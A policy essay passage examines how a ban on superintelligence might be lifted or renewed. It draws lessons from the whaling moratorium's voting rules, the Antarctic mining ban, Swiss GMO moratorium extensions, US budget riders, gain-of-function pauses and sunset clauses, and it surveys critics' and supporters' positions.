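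Members could also opt out of a Schedule change by objecting within a set period. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Norway and Russia did not, so the moratorium has never applied to those two countries.

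### After the scientists finished

The IWC's scientific committee spent eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for calculating safe catches. It allowed no hunting of a population below 54% of its natural size and set quotas that would let populations grow to more than 70%, according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. For example, if an ocean had 100,000 minke whales before hunting began, whalers could catch none while only 50,000 remained, but might get a small quota at 60,000.

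After a compromise at the Commission's 1992 meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that the ban might end the following April, so the whaling countries had reason to expect a result. But at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the formula, although its committee of about 100 scientists had backed it unanimously. The committee's chairman, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned from the post. He asked what the point was of a scientific committee whose unanimous recommendations "are treated with contempt", and he called the Commission's reasons political.

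Hammond acknowledged that adopting the formula would not have ended the moratorium. The Commission still had to debate whether whalers could kill whales humanely and how international observers would check their catches. A letter in reply, *Politics and science in the whaling debate* in The Independent, asked whether he expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission, and argued that nobody outside the committee had yet shown the committee's simulations were right.

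The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the formula as completing the "main scientific component" of a wider scheme, but barred its use until the Schedule also contained rules on inspection, observers and total catches. The resolution gave a good reason for caution. The Commission had learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

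Negotiators never finished the inspection rules. In 2000, the deputy head of Japan's delegation accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of deliberately delaying the talks, according to The Japan Times' *IWC stands by whaling ban* (2000). Six years later, members voted 33 to 32 for a statement that the moratorium was no longer necessary, as the Taipei Times (2006) reported. The statement had no legal effect, because changing the Schedule would have needed 49 of those 65 votes. By 2007, the Commission recognised that the inspection talks were at an impasse.

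Opponents of whaling won a vote in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018, when the International Whaling Commission adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 to 27, with four abstentions, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. In the declaration (*Resolução CIB Florianópolis -SC*, 2018), members reaffirmed the importance of the moratorium and agreed that the Commission's role includes restoring whale populations to their "pre-industrial levels". This goal is higher than the one behind the 1994 formula, which could allow some hunting of a population at 60% of its natural size.

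Japan asked the same meeting for catch limits on healthy stocks, and for a rule that would let a simple majority change the Schedule in future. Japan lost the vote by 41 to 27, according to *Japan fails, whales benefit*, an article from the scuba-diving organisation SSI. It then left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had relied on the treaty's exemption for scientific research.

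Throughout this period, the moratorium needed no new vote to continue. When the 1998 meeting kept the catch limits at zero, the Commission only updated the dates in its catch tables, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998). The latest challenge ended in October 2026, when supporters of a resolution offering a path back to commercial whaling failed to bring it to a vote and it was withdrawn on the meeting's last day (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

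### Whether opponents changed the test

Supporters of whaling accuse their opponents of changing the conditions for ending the moratorium after the scientists had met them, and the order of events gives this accusation some support. In 1994, according to Hansard's *International Whaling Commission*, a British minister told Parliament that the scientific committee's work matched the task it was given when governments agreed the moratorium, but also restated Britain's strong support for the moratorium. A year earlier, The Independent had reported that the anti-whaling governments wanted to extend the ban indefinitely, however healthy the stocks were, which would mean that no survey of whales could have changed their votes.

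Opponents of whaling answer that they had other concerns besides the number of whales. A quota protects whales only if whalers obey it, and the Soviet Union had shown that a government could submit false figures. Greenpeace, IFAW and WWF used this argument against Japan's 2018 proposal, which would have overturned the instruction not to calculate quotas until effective enforcement rules existed. Others object to whaling itself, so population surveys and inspections could not resolve their objection. The UK Government, for example, maintained that there is "no humane way to kill a whale at sea".

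The enforcement objection was reasonable, and whaling countries could have met it by accepting independent observers on their ships, but they could not have met the ethical objection. Britain helped to propose minimum conditions for killing whales even though it considered the practice inhumane under any rules. Japan therefore had good reason to doubt that accepting strict inspections would win Britain's vote.

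But the accusation of a broken promise goes too far. The 1982 decision committed the Commission to assess the stocks and reconsider the ban by a set date. It did not say that the ban would end if the stocks recovered, as the whaling countries assumed, and governments that voted for the ban on moral grounds had never agreed to that.

A superintelligence treaty could run into the same dispute if a government voted to keep the ban because it feared unemployment or a rival's lead, but publicly cited doubts about safety. Drafters could require each government that votes against lifting the ban to name the condition it considers unmet and the evidence that would show that it had been met. Governments could still give false reasons, but they would find it harder to switch to a new objection after researchers had answered the first.

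### How many members can block a change

The IWC has 89 members. If all of them voted, changing the Schedule would require a three-quarters majority of 67 votes. Any 23 members, about a quarter of the total, could therefore keep the moratorium in place even if the other 66 governments wanted to end it.

The result would be very different if the rule required supporters of the ban to win a vote to keep it. The table applies three rules to a full vote of the 89 members and to the two occasions when members came closest to voting on the moratorium itself.

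| Voting rule | Votes needed to keep the ban | Votes needed to end it | 2006: 33 to 32 against the ban | 2018: 41 to 27 for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters to end the ban (the IWC's rule) | 23 | 67 | Ban continues | Ban continues |
| Simple majority to continue the ban | 45 | 45 | Ban ends | Ban continues |
| Three-quarters to continue the ban | 67 | 23 | Ban ends | Ban ends |

Under a simple-majority rule, the moratorium might have ended in 2006 by one vote. The table doesn't prove that whaling would have resumed, because governments might have voted differently, or tried harder to bring allies to the meeting, if the statement had been binding. But it does show how much the moratorium depends on its voting rule. The 41 governments that supported the ban in 2018 were 60% of those voting, which was more than enough to keep the ban but would have been too few to adopt a new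 one.

The threshold also makes a ban hard to restore once it has been lifted. If the IWC set new quotas and the whale populations then fell, 23 members could stop the others from returning the limits to zero. A superintelligence treaty would be safer if it required a large majority to lift the ban and a much smaller one to restore it. The easier rule for restoring the ban would help only until somebody built a superintelligent system that people could not control.

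Fewer than 23 votes are often enough to block a change because some members are absent or cannot vote. Members must pay their contributions to keep their voting rights, and in 2018 the IWC had suspended the rights of 16 members. In 2024, 14 members voted down a plan for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic that 40 members supported, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024). Those 14 governments were about 16% of the membership. The plan failed again in October 2026, by four votes, and Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* cited Greenpeace's complaint that supporters including Finland and Luxembourg had not attended.

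Both sides can also change the result by bringing in new members. In 1982, 37 governments took part in the vote on the moratorium, and by 2006 the number had grown to 66. Many of the later members have no whaling industry. Rhein-Zeitung reported that environmental groups believe Japan built an alliance of African and Caribbean states that still represents its interests in the Commission. A country with large AI companies could similarly offer small states aid or cheap computing power in return for their votes on superintelligence.

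Japan's allies remain far from the threshold for ending the moratorium. In 2024, members passed a resolution on commercial whaling by 37 to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. If the same 49 governments had voted on a Schedule change to end the ban, supporters of the change would have needed 37 votes and would probably have had about 12.

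### The Antarctic mining ban

The Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement that governments added to the Antarctic Treaty in 1991, came into force in January 1998. Article 7 bans all activities relating to mineral resources except scientific research, according to *Introducing the Protocol*, a guide by the conservation coalition ASOC.

The ban has no expiry date. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* corrects the widespread belief that it will end in 2048. From that year, any consultative party, meaning a state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, may request a conference to review the protocol. If nobody does, or if the conference changes nothing, the ban continues. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* also says that the protocol will remain in force indefinitely unless governments amend it, and that they reaffirmed their commitment to it in 2016.

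Governments could also lift the ban before 2048, but only if every consultative party agreed. The review conference makes this somewhat easier. The rules are in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25*, and to end the ban after January 2048, governments would have to take the following steps:

1. A consultative party asks for a review conference.
2. Somebody proposes an amendment that includes binding rules for mining, with an agreed way to decide whether it is acceptable and on what conditions.
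3. A majority of the parties adopt the amendment, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of the 26, so any seven can block it.
4. Three-quarters of the consultative parties ratify the amendment, including all 26 of the original ones. A single original party can therefore stop it by refusing to ratify.

The ban on Antarctic mining continues until a treaty regulating mining is in force. This is a real exit condition, although nobody has to show that mining would be safe. It is easy to verify, because anyone can check whether a treaty is in force. Governments concluded a convention to regulate Antarctic mining in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and governments negotiated the ban instead.

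Article 25 also lets any party withdraw from the protocol if a conference adopts an amendment to lift the ban but the amendment has not come into force within three years. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the party gives notice. If a conference adopted an amendment in 2049, for example, a state could give notice in 2052 and be free to mine in 2054. The United States insisted on this clause in 1991 because an earlier draft would have let any consultative party block a change forever.

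A government that wanted to mine could not use the right to withdraw on its own. It would first have to win over most of the parties and at least 20 of the original 26. If it lost the vote at the conference, the clause would give it no right to leave. Withdrawal is therefore a remedy for cases where a few states have obstructed a broad majority.

The Antarctic mining ban has held since 1998, but it has faced little pressure because companies have cheaper places to mine than a remote continent almost entirely under ice. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how the same rules would work for superintelligence, which several of the world's richest companies are already trying to build.

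### Who would hold a veto over superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China a veto each and most other governments no vote. If a treaty copied the whaling rule instead, and all 193 members of the United Nations joined and voted, lifting the ban would take 145 votes, and any 49 states could block it. Neither the United States nor China could keep the ban in place alone, and to lift it together they would need the votes of 143 other governments.

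The two countries would probably refuse to join on those terms. A government with leading AI companies would be giving up a technology it might otherwise build first, and would want some control over when the restriction ended. If it stayed out, the treaty would not bind the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

The Antarctic rules offer a compromise. All members would vote on whether to lift the ban, but the decision would take effect only if every state on a list of founders also ratified it. Governments would have a reason to join early, because only founders would get a veto. The list would have to be short. If each founder had an 80% chance of ratifying, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 64% with two founders, about 33% with five, and about 0.3% with 26, as in Antarctica.

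Vetoes over lifting a ban are easier to defend for superintelligence than for whaling. If the IWC wrongly kept the moratorium, whalers lost income but could raise the question again at the next meeting, whereas a treaty body might be unable to reverse a mistaken decision to allow superintelligence. This justifies a high threshold for lifting the ban, but if no evidence could meet it, governments would have a reason to ignore the vote and leave the treaty.

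### Waiting or leaving

Whaling governments tried several ways around the moratorium. Norway objected at the start, which left it free to hunt. It suspended commercial whaling after the 1987 season but resumed in 1993. Iceland did not object in 1982, but it left the IWC in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection that exempted it from the moratorium, and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan stayed in the IWC for three decades after it began to withdraw its objection, and argued for a change in the rules.

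Japan could wait because it continued to catch whales under the research exemption. In 1993, Norway gave its whalers a quota of 296 minke whales, 136 of them for research. A government waiting for permission to build superintelligence would get no such partial benefit unless the treaty allowed it to use weaker systems. It might also believe that each year of waiting led to deaths that new medicines could have prevented.

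Suppose two governments can each veto the end of a ban. If one is convinced that the exit conditions hold, and puts the chance that the other will agree at 5% in any given year, it should expect to wait about twenty years. Withdrawing from the ban could be much faster. Under the whaling treaty, a government that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

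The whaling treaty also makes it easy for other members to follow when one leaves. After one member gives notice, any other has a month from receiving a copy to give notice too and leave on the same date. The same rule in a superintelligence treaty would put governments under great pressure. If China gave notice, the United States would have a month to decide whether to stay in a ban that its main rival was about to leave. The agreement could collapse by the end of June, even if only one government had wanted to leave.

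A single country with enough chips could defeat the purpose of a superintelligence ban by leaving it. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission did far less damage, because the whaling moratorium still applied to nearly everyone else and Japan gave up its Antarctic hunt when it left.

Even a government confident that it can control superintelligence would have a strong reason to stay in the ban. Suppose its method is reliable and it leaves to use it. Its rivals may then leave too and build their own systems without the method, since they wouldn't have years to check it. The government's departure could therefore cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent, even if it was right about its own system. It would do better to share the method and keep trying to win the vote, as long as it trusted the others not to develop superintelligence in secret. If it suspected them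 of using the veto to catch up, the case for waiting would be much weaker.

Drafters cannot stop a powerful government from leaving, but they can make the decision slower and more visible. A treaty could require two years' notice, as the Madrid Protocol does, and keep inspectors and chip monitoring in place until the withdrawal takes effect. It could also follow the Antarctic clause and allow withdrawal only after an independent certifier has found the conditions met, most members have voted to lift the ban, and a veto has kept the ban in place for several years.

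A government with strong evidence would then have a legal route, and one that used its veto would know it could not block the others forever. But the clause would also allow a state to build superintelligence while another still believed it unsafe. That is much harder to accept than a mine in Antarctica, because the countries that had refused the risk would still have to bear it.

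## Bans that lapse unless renewed

A sunset clause lets a minority end a ban, whereas the rules for whaling and Antarctic mining let a minority keep one in force. In the US Senate, for example, 41 of the 100 members can usually stop a bill from reaching a final vote. They could block the repeal of a superintelligence ban that had no end date, but if the ban expired after five years, they could end it by blocking its renewal. The House of Representatives could also end the ban alone by not passing the renewal. A president could end it by vetoing the renewal if 34 senators refused to override the veto, and neither the president nor the members of Congress who blocked renewal would have to claim that superintelligence was safe.

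Legislators have renewed some temporary bans for decades with little argument and let others expire while most of the public still wanted them. The need for renewal is therefore not always as heavy a burden on a ban's supporters as it appears.

### Switzerland's five-year ban on modified crops

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops and raising genetically modified farm animals. About 55% voted yes, according to Buhl's *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020), a report on a later extension, the sponsors mainly wanted Swiss farmers to be able to market their food as free of genetic modification, which most of the population disliked. They also wanted time for more research and for rules to protect conventional farms.

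The moratorium allowed research, so it avoided the problem Ball worries about, that a ban might prohibit the research needed to end it. Scientists could study modified plants in laboratories and, with permission, in open fields, so that they could gather evidence before the ban ran out. The moratorium still doesn't cover field trials or the sale of modified food and animal feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the federal biosafety committee (SECB).

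The government also paid for that research. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants* describes a programme that cost 12 million Swiss francs and ran from 2007 to 2011. Its researchers examined risks to health and the environment, economic benefits, and whether modified and traditional crops could coexist on small Swiss farms.

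In 2012 the programme's leaders concluded that modified plants are not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. Isliker, Fischer and Hettich (2026), in *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel*, quote their reasoning that any breeding method can produce a harmful plant, so regulators should assess the plant itself and how farmers use it. *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians*, a report in the newspaper TagesWoche, went further, claiming that the study had found "no risk of any kind".

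Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, once before these findings and four times after them.

| Decision | New end date | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 2013 | More time for the scientific groundwork |
| March 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition, and the reputation of Swiss farming |
| June 2017 | December 2021 | The same, plus doubts about how the two kinds of crop could coexist |
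| March 2022 | December 2025 | Public opposition, and open legal questions about gene editing |
| June 2025 | December 2030 | Time to finish a new law on gene-edited plants |

The ban was adopted for five years and will have lasted 25 by the end of 2030. Missing research was the main argument for only the first extension. After the research produced reassuring results, politicians relied on public opinion and marketing instead. Both concerns were already among the sponsors' aims in 2005, but no field trial could have settled them.

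The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021) reports that the national academies, the universities and the main research funder took no explicit position on the fourth extension of the moratorium on genetically modified crops, because they considered that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. It also reports that the federal biosafety committee opposed the extension. Of the 116 organisations and authorities that gave an opinion, 80% supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied. Under the 2025 statement on superintelligence, a ban would also continue in such a case, because strong evidence of safety would not end it without public buy-in.

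Isliker and colleagues argue that the moratorium is no longer a proportionate way to protect health and the environment. They may well be right, but their argument doesn't settle whether a country may keep its farms free of modified crops because its people prefer it.

A renewal deadline doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider a ban. The Swiss government consulted widely before the fourth extension of the country's genetic engineering moratorium, but in 2024 the lower house's science committee skipped the usual public consultation on the fifth. The committee (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates) explained in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024) that it expected to learn nothing new because everyone's position was already known. The lower house then passed the extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council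 wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). In the upper house nobody voted against it and two members abstained, according to Swissinfo.

The lack of replacement rules made renewal easier to defend. In 2017 Parliament rejected the government's proposed rules for growing modified and conventional crops in the same country, and cancelled the government's duty to write detailed ones. If the ban had lapsed, farmers could have applied to grow modified crops without those rules. In 2022 Parliament ordered the government to draft a law for gene-edited plants by mid-2024. The government missed the deadline, partly because it wanted to see what the European Union would do, and Parliament extended the ban to give it more time. The committee had proposed two more years, but Parliament granted the five that the government requested.

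Business groups objected. economiesuisse's *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025) called the longer extension unnecessary, and scienceindustries' *New breeding methods* (2026) said in June 2026 that the draft law was still far stricter than the new European rules. But the parliamentary committee found that the moratorium had had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy, which helps explain why so few members opposed it. Renewing a ban on superintelligence would cost the economy much more.

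Swiss voters may get another say on genetic modification. In February 2026, campaigners handed in 137,000 signatures for an initiative that would require labels and a risk assessment for every genetically modified organism, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*.

### One-year bans in the American budget

The American ban on trials with genetically modified embryos lapses each year unless Congress renews it, because it is part of the annual budget. Congress added the ban in December 2015 as a rider, a provision attached to a law on another subject. It was one paragraph in a funding law of about 2,000 pages. Its main supporter was Robert Aderholt, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee for the Food and Drug Administration's budget.

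Under drug regulations, researchers can normally begin a clinical trial 30 days after the agency receives their application, unless the agency objects. The rider bars the agency from spending money to acknowledge any application for research that deliberately creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. The agency must treat such an application as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

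Congress has renewed the rider with each later funding law, usually without a separate vote or much debate. The main exception came in 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of a draft budget. The full committee put it back within two weeks. He Jiankui had announced the edited twins only six months earlier, and few members wanted to appear to legalise what he had done.

The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation, which the British Parliament approved in 2015. American legislators who support that treatment but oppose other changes to embryos have had no comparable vote. They would have to reopen a budget bill to get one, while the rider's supporters only have to keep its text in the bill.

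The rider tends to survive even a budget deadlock, because when Congress can't agree on a new funding law, it usually passes a temporary one that carries the old conditions forward. Since 1996, a similar rider has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Congress must keep renewing both bans, but in practice they are almost permanent.

Budget riders can also disappear quickly. From the early 1980s, Congress used them to stop new oil and gas leases off much of the American coast. It renewed those bans for more than 25 years, then left them out of a temporary funding law in September 2008, two months after oil reached a record price. Congress didn't have to find that drilling had become safer to let the bans lapse. They had been easier to keep while oil was cheap, and a superintelligence rider would probably come under similar pressure as soon as one company claimed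 to be close to building superintelligence.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked scientists to voluntarily pause any such work it already funded. The pause followed embarrassing laboratory accidents at federal agencies that summer, including the possible exposure of staff to anthrax and the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted roughly half.

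This pause was to last until the government had completed a review and adopted a new policy, and it had no expiry date. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, estimated the risks and benefits in a report of more than 1,000 pages. The National Academies held two public meetings, and a federal biosecurity board recommended in May 2016 extra scrutiny for a small subset of experiments. Funding became available again in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals for research that might create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus.

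The officials who lifted the pause had to set up a way of judging proposals, but they didn't have to find that the experiments were safe. The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar condition for ending its pause on advanced AI. The framework the officials set up was narrow. In its first years the department's panel reviewed only a handful of projects, and critics objected that the panel worked largely in secret.

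A one-year sunset clause would have ended the pause in October 2015, two months before the contractor published even a draft of its assessment. Reviews often take longer than their organisers expect. If the deadline comes before the evidence does, legislators must either renew the restriction without having learned anything or let it lapse.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a second halt. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy, which was due within 120 days. The officials missed that deadline in early September, but the suspension continued, because the order tied it to the finished policy and set no consequence for missing the date. The delay therefore kept researchers waiting, whereas a sunset clause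 would have ended the suspension at the deadline.

### What usually happens at the deadline

American states ran the largest experiment with sunset clauses. Colorado passed a general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within five years. Under these laws, certain government agencies closed on a set date unless legislators renewed them. By the time political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and the savings were often disappointing.

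Texas kept its system, in which a commission with its own staff examines each agency, usually every twelve years, and reports before the legislature votes. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies this way but renewed most of those reviewed, usually with changes the commission recommended. The Swiss committee that expected to learn nothing had no such report. Reviews are more likely to influence a renewal when somebody has the staff and the duty to write them in time.

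Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws improve decisions. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that such laws let legislators act while they are uncertain and decide again when they know more. Rebecca Kysar was more sceptical in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), partly because each expiry date gives interest groups a new reason to lobby, and legislators a new chance to ask them for donations. The American tax credit for business research fits her description. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it 16 times, sometimes after it had lapsed, and made it permanent in the December 2015 law that contained the embryo rider.

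These records probably overstate how often legislators would renew a ban on superintelligence. Companies that receive a tax credit lobby to renew it, and the staff and clients of a threatened agency lobby to keep it open, but companies under a ban would lobby to let it expire. The people the ban protects are more numerous but much less organised, and they would have to lobby again every few years.

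The American ban on assault weapons lapsed even though polls found that most Americans supported it. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year term. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to another gun bill, but then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on a renewal, and the ban expired that September. There was a case for letting it expire, since researchers had concluded that its effect on gun violence was small at best, but opponents didn't have to win that argument because the ban would end unless Congress acted.

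A law can lapse even when both chambers want to keep it. Three surveillance powers that Congress granted after the September 2001 attacks, two of them in the Patriot Act, expired on 15 March 2020. The House had voted to renew them with changes. The Senate passed its own version two months after they expired, but the chambers never agreed on a common text.

### A sunset clause for superintelligence

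The best argument for a sunset clause is that conditions written today may make little sense in twenty years. California's nuclear moratorium has lasted since 1976 because lifting it requires a finding that depends on federal officials. If legislators had needed to renew it every decade, they would at least have had to explain why they still wanted it. A superintelligence ban could similarly outlive its reasons if researchers solved the control problem in a way its drafters had not foreseen, for instance with a type of AI that the statutory test didn't fit.

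An expiry date might also help a ban to pass. A legislator who thought the danger was real but uncertain could more easily vote for a five-year ban than for one with no stated end. Supporters would then have a reason to keep their evidence current, because they would need it to persuade a new legislature to renew the ban.

The ban could lapse by accident or deadlock before anyone knows how to control superintelligence. Suppose researchers need 20 years to learn how, which is also how long the 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* would keep superintelligence from being built. Suppose also that each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, independent of the others. With a five-year term, legislators must renew the ban three times, and it has about an 86% chance of lasting the full 20 years. With a one-year term, they must renew it 19 times, and the chance falls to about 38%. A ban renewed through a rider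 in a budget that Congress has to pass may be much more likely to last, but legislators would then renew it without the fresh look that is supposed to justify the sunset clause.

A short lapse matters more for a ban on superintelligence than for most laws. Congress can restore an expired tax credit and backdate it, but it can't undo a training run. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that speed, would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A lapse as long as the two months before the Senate voted on the surveillance powers would leave time for two such runs, though that amount of training wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence.

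Developers would also know the expiry date in advance. They could buy chips, design the training run, collect the data and train smaller models up to the legal limit, then start the forbidden run as soon as the ban expired. This preparation would be legal unless the ban covered it. It would also give the companies' investors a large stake in preventing renewal, since the companies' equipment would be worth much less if the ban continued.

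An approaching expiry date could weaken a treaty while it was still in force, because each government would have to worry about the others' preparations. If a ban expired at the end of 2035, the United States and China might both spend 2034 getting ready for it to lapse, even if each preferred to renew it, because neither could be sure of the other's vote.

A sunset clause is a poor default for the central ban because letting the ban lapse by mistake could be irreversible, whereas a mistaken renewal could be corrected at the next vote. Delay still has drawbacks, and a ban that nobody has to defend could prolong them for decades.

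### Deadlines that leave the ban in place

Legislators can require regular votes on whether a law should continue, yet let it stay in force if no vote takes place. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, which created emergency powers for the Covid-19 pandemic, required ministers to ask the House of Commons every six months to agree that its temporary provisions "should not yet expire". If members refused, ministers had to end those provisions within 21 days, but if no vote took place, the provisions continued until the Act's two-year limit.

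Members never refused to renew the powers. In September 2020 they approved them by 330 votes to 24 after a debate of about 90 minutes. They had to accept or reject the temporary provisions together. A superintelligence law could instead let legislators vote separately on the ban itself, the limits on training and the restrictions on research.

A duty to consider a vote is much weaker than a duty to hold one. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending any national emergency a president has declared. Congress ignored this for more than four decades, and the emergencies continued. But when Congress approved American membership of the World Trade Organization in 1994, it allowed a member to force a vote on withdrawal every five years. Membership continued without needing renewal, but opponents got two recorded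 votes in the House, which rejected withdrawal by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

A law banning superintelligence could schedule a vote every four years, after a certifier had published a report on the exit conditions. Any member could bring the question to the floor, and the ban would continue unless both chambers voted to lift it. Legislators who voted to keep it would have to do so publicly, with the evidence in front of them. They could still ignore the evidence, but they couldn't keep the ban by avoiding the subject.

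Another option is to ban superintelligence with no end date but have limits on weaker systems expire after three or five years unless legislators renew them. Those limits are more likely to become outdated, and a mistaken lapse would do less damage as long as the main ban held. The British draft bill already treats its emergency orders this way.

Drafters who still want the main ban to expire could write its replacement when they write the ban. On the expiry date, a licensing system would take over automatically, and nobody could build superintelligence without individual approval. This would avoid the Swiss problem, in which the lack of other rules became a reason for another extension. It would also make deadlock less dangerous, although companies would then lobby over how strict the licences were.

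The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and training data on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

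The bill doesn't ban superintelligence, and a developer that took part could release its system even if the tests went badly. But before the renewal vote, Congress would receive the department's recommendations for a permanent system of oversight, which the department would have to make within 360 days and update every year. The department would also assess whether AI systems might become superintelligent or escape human control, and propose ways to prevent or manage this, including nationalisation. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

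The seven-year limit applies only to the testing programme. The ban on releasing systems without taking part in the programme has no end date. If Congress let the programme lapse, a developer could argue that it no longer had to take part. But the bill, read literally, would then forbid the release of any system above the threshold, because nobody could take part. A court would probably prefer the developer's reading, but a superintelligence ban whose certifier had an expiry date could leave the same doubt over far more dangerous systems. Its drafters could avoid this by stating that the ban continues and naming who takes over the certifier's work.

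## Whether the conditions amount to a permanent ban

If a ban on superintelligence had no certifier, or its certifier's mandate had run out, the ban could last forever without anyone deciding that it should. Some opponents suspect that a permanent ban is the real aim of the exit clause. The reader of thezvi's blog who called the conditions an excuse to block AI "more or less forever" added that the ban would last only until secret military work, or open progress in China, showed that development had gone ahead anyway. The best-known critics make other objections, and supporters of a ban disagree about whether permanence would be bad.

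### What critics and supporters want

Ball made his fullest case in the debate with Tegmark, which Shapira published on 21 November 2025. He objects that researchers can't find out from theory alone whether a superintelligent system is safe. "You have to actually build the thing to some extent," he said, and then study it in a constrained setting. He argues that under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do that, and it would have a monopoly, perhaps as a cartel of governments. His worst fear is tyranny, in which a few people control AI as a tool of violence and a large underclass has little power, and he thinks licensing would make that more likely. In Shapira's transcript, he does not claim that the conditions are impossible to meet or that they hide a permanent ban.

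Ball said he would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence. This may be because a permanent ban needs no authorised laboratory, while a ban that lasts until somebody proves safety probably does. Thezvi suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay published three days after the statement, argues that the ban would be futile because research would move to China, rogue states and criminal groups, leaving only outlaws to build superintelligence. The essay also opposes any ban on the grounds that creating superintelligent "mind children" is a cosmic duty, an objection that no exit clause would resolve. A ban that nobody obeyed could hardly be permanent, so a critic could consistently call the ban both futile and permanent only by expecting law-abiding countries to obey it forever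 while others went ahead.

Tegmark compares the conditions to the approval that governments already require for medicines and aircraft, which doesn't permanently ban either. He is willing to wait for superintelligence, saying that "if we could do it safely in 20 years instead," people would be much better off using controllable AI tools until then.

One of Tegmark's examples, the drug thalidomide, shows that a refusal can end decades later. It harmed far fewer American babies than he said, because the US regulator had refused to approve it for morning sickness. In 1998, almost four decades after the first application, the regulator approved it for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent exposure during pregnancy.

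But Tegmark's comparison is weakest on development, which is also where Ball's objection is strongest. Medicines law mainly restricts selling a new drug, not making one. A company can invent a drug and test it on volunteers before it applies for approval, and an aircraft maker can build a prototype and fly it. The 2025 statement would prohibit development itself, so nobody could run the equivalent of a clinical trial on a superintelligent system.

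Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to prevent superintelligence "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which they think could take decades. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but consider superintelligence uniquely dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says a conference would review the treaty every three years. The ban would therefore be formally reviewed about ten times in thirty years, though no review would require a change.

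MIRI's aim is still to build superintelligence one day. Its summary says the treaty would allow time for research into "the safe design of superhuman minds". Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appear to agree. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

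By contrast, Sanders, Casar and the 30% of Americans who chose "never" in the Future of Life Institute's poll would see a ban without an exit as a success.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call the ban permanent may mean that its conditions are impossible to meet, that the conditions could be met but nobody could certify that they had been, or that politicians would keep the ban even after certification. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

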